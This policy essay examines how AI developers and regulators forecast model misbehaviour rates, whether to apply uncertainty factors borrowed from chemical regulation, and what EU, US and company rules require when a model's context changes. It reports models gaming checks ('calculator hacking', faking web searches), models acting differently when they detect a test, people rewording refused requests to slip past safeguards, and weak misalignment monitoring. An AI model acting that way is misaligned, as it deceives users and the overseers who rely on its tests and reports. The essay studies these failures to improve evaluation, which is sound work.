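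Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial tasks, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 without making the model riskier. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement was about threefold for one small model. This is promising, but the training needs examples of the rare prompts, so it is unlikely to help with kinds of prompt that nobody has thought of.

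### New tools, new users and very rare failures

All these forecasts assume that future use will resemble past use. If OpenAI gives ChatGPT a tool for making payments, past conversations won't show what the model does with it. Williams and colleagues say that their good results with changed conversations are not evidence that the method can handle sudden changes in what a model can do. Simulating the new tool could help, but someone would still have to guess what people will ask for.

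New kinds of user cause the same difficulty. If a company that mainly serves office workers opens its chatbot to schools, few of its past conversations will have been with children. Existing users may also behave differently with a more capable model, handing over a whole project where they once asked for help with a paragraph. Attackers deliberately adapt to each model, so old attacks are a particularly poor guide to new ones. Jones and colleagues did not test their method on any of these changes.

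Very rare failures are hard to forecast even if the way people use the model doesn't change. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Jones and colleagues' method could in principle forecast rarer failures than a simulation would show, but they checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

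OpenAI therefore treats deployment simulation as a supplement to red-teaming and targeted tests for severe risks. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

Forecasting can also continue after release, when the developer has real conversations involving the new tools and users. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the riskiest real prompts as they arrive and updating the forecast of how long the model can run before a serious failure becomes likely. This would work best if the developer released the model to a small group first, because after a wide release the predicted failure could happen the same day, leaving little time to act on the warning.

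## Should AI evaluations use uncertainty factors?

Uncertainty factors would be useful for common kinds of misbehaviour, because developers can count how often these occur and compare the counts with past forecasts. The factors would help little with deliberate attacks, new tools or models that behave differently in tests. Anthropic and the EU have included safety margins in their rules for AI, but neither calculated a margin from past errors.

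### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to design the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It measured this safety buffer in effective compute, roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without better training methods. It aimed for a sixfold buffer and planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

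Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a buffer of six, the test gives a warning from 100 units. A model with 99 units passes, and Anthropic tests it again after a fourfold increase, at 396 units, where it fails. The model is then at almost four times the warning level but still well below 600, so training can continue for a while during testing. Anthropic chose six to exceed the fourfold testing interval and gave no evidence about how wrong such tests tend to be.

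In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It could not predict a buffer with confidence using its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged that this posed minimal risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold increase only as one of two triggers for a full round of tests. The other was six months of improvements in how people use and fine-tune models. Anthropic would also informally forecast how much test results might improve before the next round, and allow unspecified "headroom" in case someone stole or modified the model. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

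In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version had committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time longer studies finished.

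Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic also recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety instead of following preset safety levels. This gives developers more flexibility, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. Little evidence supported the sixfold buffer, but because it was a number, Anthropic could see within about a year that its tests had not established that buffer.

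*Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, tentatively suggested a much larger gap, with companies setting successive risk thresholds a hundredfold apart. If the higher threshold were a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 before safeguards, the lower one would be 1 in a million. The lower threshold would give an early warning only if companies could estimate such small risks.

### The safety margin in the EU's code

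The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out commitments for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Its drafters expected the underlying legal obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

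A company that signs the Code has to define how much risk is acceptable and include a safety margin when it decides whether to release a model. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the assessment is wrong, or that people get around the safeguards. For errors in the assessment, the Code's examples are "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments". Under-elicitation means that testers failed to bring out everything the model could do. Ecologists use historical accuracy to calculate an uncertainty factor.

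The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk. It also lets companies express a risk in words such as "moderate", which can't be multiplied by a numerical factor such as 10. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeats the phrase "appropriate safety margins" in the outline of its sample framework for the Code. But companies must describe their margins to the EU's AI Office when they justify a release, so the office could compare margins between companies and, over time, with actual outcomes.

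### Calculating a factor from past forecasts

OpenAI's deployment simulations provide enough data for a rough calculation. As with the factor for tropical waters, the first step is to calculate ratios:

Ratio = real rate / forecast rate

The forecasts by Williams and colleagues for GPT-5.4 give 20 ratios, one for each kind of misbehaviour. A factor of 2 would have covered 15 of them (75%), and a factor of 5 would have covered 19 (95%). Covering the last, for calculator hacking, would have required a factor of 21.

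Ecologists would often fit a curve to the ratios instead. A log-normal curve with 75% of ratios below 2 and 95% below 5 has a mean of 0.024 and a standard deviation of 0.410, in base-10 logarithms. To cover 99% of forecasts,

log F = 0.024 + 2.326 × 0.410 = 0.978

so F is about 9.5, which a regulator would probably round to 10.

Suppose the regulator allows each kind of misbehaviour in at most 20 of every 100,000 replies (an invented limit). With a factor of 10, a model passes if its forecast is no higher than 2. GPT-5.4's forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7, so it would have passed, but the real rate was 35.2. With a factor of 21, the highest passing forecast would have been 0.95, and GPT-5.4 would have failed.

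According to the fitted curve, an error this large should occur about once in 1,200 forecasts, but it occurred once in 20. Probably the curve describes only ordinary errors and this one had a different cause, though OpenAI may have been unlucky.

A factor of 21 is only the largest error so far, so it is not a reliable upper limit either. If the next forecast is as likely as any of the first 20 to have the largest error, it has a 1 in 21 chance of being off by more than that factor. A developer would need 59 independent forecasts to be 95% confident that the largest error among them is at least as large as 95% of future errors.

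### What would a larger factor cost?

A larger factor stops more models that would have stayed within the limit. The table applies the limit of 20 to three of OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4:

| Factor | Highest forecast that passes | Help with violent wrongdoing (forecast 15.9, real 15.9) | Encouraging emotional reliance (forecast 10.6, real 32.1) | Calculator hacking (forecast 1.7, real 35.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
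| 1 | 20 | Passes, correctly | Passes, wrongly | Passes, wrongly |
| 2 | 10 | Fails, needlessly | Fails, correctly | Passes, wrongly |
| 10 | 2 | Fails, needlessly | Fails, correctly | Passes, wrongly |
| 21 | 0.95 | Fails, needlessly | Fails, correctly | Fails, correctly |

Even with an uncertainty factor of only 2, the forecast for violent wrongdoing would be rejected, although it was exactly right. A real regulator would also set different limits for different harms, since helping with violence is much worse than pretending to search the web.

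Suppose a developer forecasts a rate of 1.7 for each of 20 releases, and its forecast errors match those for GPT-5.4. The real rate would be at most 3.4 for 15 releases, between 3.4 and 8.5 for four, and 35.2 for one. Applying a factor of 21 would stop all 20 releases to prevent one from exceeding the limit. That might be worthwhile for help with violence, but it would be hard to justify for calculator hacking.

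A larger uncertainty factor also requires larger tests. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 15,000 replies without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 20 per 100,000, and about 315,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.95 per 100,000.

A failed forecast doesn't have to block the release. When a chemical fails a cheap test, its manufacturer can pay for a more realistic one, and an AI developer could similarly check its simulation on a model already in use. GPT-5.2's real rate of calculator hacking was 11.0 per 100,000. Suppose a simulation of GPT-5.2 had shown a rate of only 0.5 (an invented figure). OpenAI would then have known before releasing GPT-5.4 that the simulation underestimated the rate by a factor of 22. It could have multiplied its forecast of 1.7 by 22, much as regulators multiply a limit by a river's water-effect ratio, and predicted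 a rate of about 37. This correction works only if the simulation has the same fault for both models. But it would apply only to the kind of misbehaviour that the simulation gets wrong, whereas a general factor of 21 would tighten the requirement for all 20 kinds.

### Where AI differs from chemicals

An uncertainty factor based on past errors is useful only if future errors resemble them. Ecologists also assume that they will, but this assumption is less justified for AI.

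A regulator can divide a chemical's concentration by 10, but AI has no single dose, and a permission can't be divided this way. Developers can still divide some quantities. A company that has tested an agent with payments of up to $1,000 could cap them at $100 when it deploys the agent, or release the agent to a tenth of its customers first.

**Jumps and reversals.** Less of a chemical usually does less harm, but a small change to an AI system can have a sudden effect. A model that can only draft emails never sends one to the wrong person. Once it gets a tool to send them, it can, and multiplying its earlier error rate of zero by an uncertainty factor of 10 would not predict this. The same change can also have opposite effects on different models, as the map-reduce scaffold did on flattery in Gringras's experiment.

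Attackers look for the prompts most likely to get past a model's safeguards, whereas pollution doesn't seek out the most sensitive fish in a river. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 2 of every 100,000 ordinary replies, but in every reply to someone who has found a way around its safeguards. The second rate is 50,000 times the first, and no factor based on ordinary use would cover that difference.

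**Test recognition.** A model that misbehaves only when it doesn't detect a test could have a misbehaviour rate of zero in tests, and multiplying that rate by an uncertainty factor would leave the forecast at zero. Hsu and Arnesen also found models that behaved worse in tests than in real use. For those models, the test result was already too pessimistic, and a factor would make the forecast more so.

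**Change over time.** Food regulators have used an uncertainty factor of 100 since the 1950s, and the older chemicals are as toxic now as they were then. OpenAI released four models in the GPT-5 series in about seven months, and the errors in evaluating one may not resemble those in evaluating the next. In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, Miranda Bogen, who writes about AI governance, notes that the number of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying and minor changes can affect their safety. She adds that restricting AI can limit free expression, which is not a concern with industrial chemicals.

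**Shared causes.** The tropical factor is based on data for 18 chemicals from many separate toxicity tests, so a mistake in one test affected only one chemical. OpenAI made all 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts with the same software, which probably caused most of the largest errors, so the 20 ratios contain less information than 20 independent ones. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the correction for repeated prompts would be 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the 20 ratios would be worth only about three independent ones.

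### Starting with a rough factor

Many uncertainty factors for chemicals began as rough conventions, and researchers have since revised some of them with better data. An uncertainty factor for AI evaluations could start the same way.

Developers could also correct an uncertainty factor much faster than toxicologists can. Toxicologists can rarely check a safe dose against what happens to people, whereas OpenAI can compare its forecasts with real conversations soon after a release. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing both the forecasts and the later checks in system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models. If OpenAI also published a factor meant to cover 95% of forecasts, anyone could count how often the real rate exceeded the forecast by more than that factor. If that happened in 20 of the next 100 forecasts, the factor would clearly be too small, and if it never happened,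 the factor could probably be lowered.

This doesn't work for disasters that should never happen, because a developer can't wait for a series of biological attacks to find out whether its margin was large enough. It can still check some of the steps leading to a disaster, such as how often testers underestimated what a model could do, but those checks don't provide a record of how forecasts compared with actual disasters.

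### Which errors need a new test instead?

In European streams, larger safety factors could have reduced the harm from mixtures of pesticides and from moderately low exposure forecasts, but not from spills or damaged habitat. AI errors divide in a similar way:

| AI error | Closest pesticide equivalent | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts are two to five times too low | Concentrations are moderately above the forecast | A factor |
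| Many kinds of misbehaviour are each just under the limit | Several pesticides are in one stream | A factor, or a limit on the total |
| A model gets new tools | Insecticides of a new type are tested only on water fleas | A new test |
| A model behaves differently in tests | None | More realistic tests, and monitoring |
| Someone steals a model or removes its safeguards | Pesticides come from spills and farmyard drains | Better security and access controls |
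| Reviewers stop checking the model's work | A weakened riverbank erodes | Monitoring of the whole system |

Many small risks add up even if every forecast is accurate. If a model misbehaves in 20 different ways, each in 15 of every 100,000 replies, every rate is below the limit of 20 per 100,000. But if each kind of misbehaviour occurs in different replies, 300 of every 100,000 replies contain misbehaviour. An uncertainty factor of 5 would lower the limit for each forecast to 4 per 100,000, so the 20 forecasts could total at most 80. A limit on the total would be more precise, because it would not penalise a model that misbehaves in only one way.

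Neonicotinoid insecticides are the best warning against relying on an uncertainty factor when a model gets new tools. Water flea tests underestimated their danger so badly that no practical factor would have been enough, but adding a test on midge larvae solved most of the problem. An AI developer that tests refusals only in chat and then applies a factor to cover agents is making a similar mistake. It would learn much more by giving the model tools and running the test again.

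Before applying an uncertainty factor, a developer should ask whether its past forecasts covered the same kinds of tools, users and training as the new one. If they did, the past errors are some guide to the new ones. If the model is about to get access to bank accounts for the first time, the developer has no relevant errors to calculate a factor from.

### Should AI borrow methods from other industries?

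The differences between AI and chemicals are part of a broader objection to borrowing methods from other industries. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that most standards for managing AI risk predate today's general-purpose systems, and that rapid change has prevented a stable scientific consensus. If researchers don't agree on how to measure a risk, they will struggle to agree on an uncertainty factor for it. But Ziosi and colleagues also find that AI companies' safety practices often conflict with established risk management, so they don't treat the novelty of AI as a reason to ignore older methods.

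AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues for borrowing risk management methods from other industries. It argues that AI risk is unusual because it changes quickly, involves adversaries, takes many forms and threatens society as well as the company responsible. No other industry faces all four problems, but banks deal with fast-moving risks, cybersecurity teams with attackers, large companies with many kinds of risk at once, and environmental regulators with harm to the public.

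The essay gives only weak support for uncertainty factors. It recommends environmental risk assessment because that method combines different types of harm and evidence, but it doesn't discuss safety factors. It also warns against borrowing from industries where technology changes slowly, such as nuclear power. That warning would apply to factors regulators set once and kept for decades, but less to factors they recalculated after each release.

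Ecology can also contribute its theoretical models of populations and ecosystems. *The Ecology of AI Risk*, a RAND study (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), uses such models to derive three indicators of AI risk.

### Who chooses the default?

Bogen worries more about who sets a default than about whether it suits the technology, concluding that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". Her example is from the 1970s, when US agencies used the same studies but estimated the same chemical's risk very differently, because they made different assumptions about how to extrapolate from high doses in animals to low doses in people.

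Bogen's main recent example is radiation. US regulators have long assumed that any dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider this assumption and adopt fixed limits, as part of a plan to build more nuclear power plants. Bogen says that no new health data prompted the order. Such a change can loosen safety rules without anyone having to argue openly that people should accept more risk.

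An uncertainty factor for AI would be open to the same pressure. Someone could use OpenAI's 20 forecasts to defend a factor of 2, 5, 10 or 21, and GPT-5.4 would pass on calculator hacking with any of the first three. A company that wanted to release the model could choose 5, say truthfully that that factor covers 95% of past cases, and appear cautious.

Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicine and aviation, and finds that government agencies usually decide how much risk is acceptable in those industries. AI companies mostly decide for themselves. Even under the EU's Code, each company proposes its own risk levels and margin, though it has to justify them to the AI Office.

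Bogen favours the solution in a 1983 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, known as the Red Book, which separated estimating a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. For AI, researchers could publish the ratios of real to forecast rates, and a public body could choose the limit and the share of cases to cover. The two tasks would still overlap, because the researchers' technical decisions can have a large effect on policy. For example, if they left out calculator hacking because they had since fixed the software, the factor needed to cover all the remaining forecasts would fall from 21 to 5. They would therefore need to publish the factor both with and without calculator hacking.

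Bogen also cites a warning from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that refining risk estimates could become a permanent excuse for delay. A developer could, for example, insist on collecting 59 independent forecasts before accepting any factor. A regulator could avoid this by setting a provisional factor and offering to lower it for companies that publish good forecasting records. This would give companies a reason to collect the data quickly.

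## What do rules and company practice require when the context changes?

When a model gets new tools or a new use, an uncertainty factor is little help, and someone has to test the model again. The EU's AI Act will make retesting a legal duty for some systems, and the EU's Code of Practice lists changes that should make a developer reconsider its evidence. US guidance is voluntary and mostly covers how to run and report a test.

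### Duties that follow a system's purpose

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must manage its risks, test it, inform the organisations that use it and make human oversight possible.

A provider's assessment duties depend on the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A provider therefore can't describe a narrow use in the manual and advertise a wide one. A narrow purpose, like a driverless car's operational design domain, requires less testing but rules out more customers.

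The provider also has to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a vendor might sell a tool that ranks job applicants for a recruiter to review. Busy recruiters may reject everyone outside the top ten without reading their applications. The vendor didn't intend this use but could easily have predicted it.

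In the EU AI Act's definition of misuse, the intention that counts is the provider's, because the definition of intended purpose refers to the provider. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) complains that the definition of misuse doesn't explain this. The handbook is more convincing when it says that "substantial modification", the main trigger for a new assessment, is hard to apply.

### Which changes need a new assessment?

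After a substantial modification, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the process of showing that it meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A vendor that planned and assessed monthly retraining from the start can continue it without a new assessment. If the vendor adds an unplanned feature that scores recorded interviews, the system will probably need a new one.

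A customer can also take on a provider's duties by changing what a system is for. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant Copilot, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company could then become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it, which one lawyer calls a potential "massive time bomb". The duty falls on whoever knows about the new use, but that company is usually much less able than Microsoft to test the model.

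Both triggers require someone to change the system or its purpose. If a factory closes and a hiring tool receives applications from much older people than those in its test, neither the tool nor its purpose has changed. The old test results may no longer hold, but the shift in applicants does not meet the definition of a substantial modification, so it does not trigger a new assessment. The provider has to catch the problem through its own monitoring.

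Mukundan and colleagues propose filling this gap with a "Validity Case", a document that links each claim about people to its evidence and to the uses that the evidence justifies. If the evidence stopped supporting a claim, the institution would have to narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions that the claim had affected. The Act does not require a Validity Case.

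Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring. The deadline for systems intended for public authorities is 2 August 2030. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

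### Borrowing evidence from a similar model

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to test against. Ziosi and colleagues list defining a system's intended and unintended uses as an open problem in managing AI risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by requiring tests to match the model's expected use, including its scaffold and tools. It also requires developers to consider how others use similar models, unless they can rule out those uses for their own.

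The Code lets a developer skip some work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must know it well, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
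- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk materially.

The developer judges each risk separately. Suppose a smaller model scores 58% on a biology test where the reference model scores 62%, but 47% on a hacking test where the reference model scores 40%. The developer could rely on the reference model for biological risk, if the other conditions hold, but would need a full evaluation for hacking. A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside testing for that risk. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

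This is much like ecologists' read-across between similar chemicals. The third condition guards only against harmful differences the developer knows about, and quick benchmarks may miss others. Accepting older models as references is also lenient, because years of use without a known disaster are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. But the most advanced new models will seldom qualify, because they usually score higher than their predecessors.

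### What should evaluators report about a test?

NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST, 2026) describes it as voluntary guidance for developers, outside evaluators and organisations that use AI. Under the draft, evaluators should state what they want to measure, whether the benchmark measures it directly or only approximately, and how they will use the result. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI* (2026), the draft treats internet access as an especially important setting, because a model with access can look up the answers.

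Under the draft, evaluators should also report the other settings, such as how many times the model tried each question, and the uncertainty in the score. They should claim no more than the test supports and consider publishing results for individual questions. The draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports these practices but calls for testing under several conditions, not just careful documentation of one. The researchers tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times and varying the wording, the data format and the faults in the tools. Agents often coped with a tool that stopped working but failed when the request was worded differently. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models' accuracy rose steadily while their reliability barely improved.

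Repeating a test can show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. If one agent always fails the same 10 of 100 tasks and another fails a different 10 on each run, both score 90%, but a hospital can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails. The researchers also want evaluators to specify whether a person will review the agent's work, since 90% may be good enough with review but far too low without it.

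A result's statistical uncertainty doesn't account for a change of setting. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model answering 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. That interval accounts for variation between sets of similar questions, but not for a new tool or kind of user. The guidance therefore asks evaluators to describe the context of use in enough detail for readers to judge how far the result generalises.

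Readers still have to make that judgement themselves. The AAIMES Network (2026), a group of government bodies that test AI, leaves the interpretation of results out of its guide to automated evaluations. A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers how to assess the real-world impact of AI systems, with many parts of an evaluation tailored to the application.

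### From Claude Mythos to Claude Fable

A developer can also change the context gradually. The Code gives the example of starting with vetted users and expanding access as monitoring results come in. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations to use in securing their software, citing a large increase in the model's hacking ability.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. The evidence for restricting the model was therefore stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Limiting access to selected users reduced exposure to the hazard without making the model less capable.

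On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This release needed evidence about whether the safeguards would recognise dangerous requests, whereas the earlier question was whether the model could hack. Epoch AI's review covered ability, so it isn't evidence of how well the safeguards recognise such requests.

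Two months of use by selected organisations can't settle the question either. Those organisations were trying to protect their own software and had little reason to disguise their requests. Some members of the public would have reason to, and some would keep rewording a refused request until one version got through. Evidence to support the June release therefore has to come from attacks on the safeguards, including repeated attempts by skilled people.

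### When low risk depends on limited ability

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's broader conclusion that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's wishes. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

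METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader without METR's access would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

A safety conclusion based on a model's limited ability no longer holds once that ability improves. A high shelf keeps medicine from a small child only until the child grows, while a locked cabinet can work for years. Developers are trying to make their models more capable, and a better scaffold or a new tool can do this without new training. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, four months after the date its claim covered.

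A safety conclusion based on safeguards can last longer than one based on a model's limited ability, because a developer can keep a monitor or a limit on permissions when it replaces the model. The developer still has to check that the monitor catches the new model's misbehaviour. Safeguards can also become less effective as attackers learn to get past them and models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But a developer can repair a safeguard, whereas it can preserve an argument from limited ability only by not making the model more capable.

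The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for a release would no longer hold. For a claim like Anthropic's, one condition could be that a model can carry out a particular kind of sabotage without help. Outsiders would then know in advance which test result should prompt a review of the justification.

### Monitoring after release

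*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six subjects: whether a system still works as intended, whether it stays available, how people interact with it, whether anyone attacks or misuses it, whether it follows the rules, and how it affects society. Rao, Keller and colleagues found that experts agree monitoring is needed but have not settled who should do it or how often.

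No one sees the whole picture:

| Who | What they can see | What they often miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Conversations with its own products, and the model's written reasoning | What happened to the patient afterwards |
| Hospital | Patients' outcomes and how staff use the system | The model's hidden reasoning, and failures at other hospitals |
| Outside evaluators under the Code | The most capable version, its reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards | Real users' conversations |
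| EU AI Office | Developers' full risk reports and reports of serious incidents | Everyday failures |

Rao and colleagues report that a lack of shared information about incidents makes monitoring harder. The Code helps a little by requiring developers to tell users and other companies how to report serious incidents. Developers must then make an initial report to the AI Office within 2 days if their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to someone's health.

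Under the Code, a developer has to update its risk report, and repeat the assessment where needed, if it has good reason to think that its case for release no longer holds. The examples are broader than the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially.
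- People use the model differently or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New findings undermine the external validity of the tests.

If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, it must finish the assessment within a "reasonable" time. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

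A developer could define a material change numerically, though the Code doesn't. Suppose a developer forecasts 10 invented facts per 100,000 replies, checks 100,000 replies a week, and starts a new evaluation if it finds 18 or more in a week. If the rate stayed at the forecast level, chance would trigger a new evaluation in about 1.4% of weeks. If the rate doubled, about 70% of weeks would trigger one. The same check would rarely catch a one-in-a-million failure. Monitoring also misses problems that nobody checks for, as happened with many pesticides in European streams.

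### How many configurations should a developer test?

Testing every configuration would catch changes that one test misses. For example, a scaffold that is harmless for one model can make another less safe. But ten types of user and six sets of tools make 60 configurations, and adding a few languages and levels of oversight can bring the total to 600. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. At that pace, a single team would need 48 years to test all 600 one after another, though it could automate much of the repetition.

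The case for a single test is that many differences between deployment contexts hardly matter, and that one thorough test can reveal more than hundreds of shallow ones. For instance, two of Gringras's three scaffolds hardly changed the average safety score. The Code also says developers need not repeat the parts of an assessment that are still appropriate.

Testing a single configuration works best for dangerous abilities, if testers choose the one most likely to reveal them. If a model can't complete an attack with the best tools, expert help and no safeguards, it probably can't do so in an ordinary chat window. This approach doesn't work for misbehaviour, because nobody knows beforehand which configuration is the worst. Adding tools may make a model more or less careful, depending on the model.

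To test for misbehaviour, developers can use a method from software testing that covers every pair of features at least once, such as each language with each set of tools. This takes 60 well-chosen configurations instead of all 600. It may miss a failure that requires three features together, such as a distressed user, a rare language and no human review.

Developers can then focus the remaining effort where a failure would cost most. Suppose there is a 10% chance that removing human review doubles the invented medical-records agent's misbehaviour rate. The doubling would add $500,000 of expected harm a month, so a test that could prevent it is worth up to $50,000 in the first month. If the test costs $20,000, the hospital should run it. For the homework chatbot, a 10% chance of a doubled rate adds only $25 of expected harm a month, so the same $20,000 test would take 67 years to pay for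 itself.
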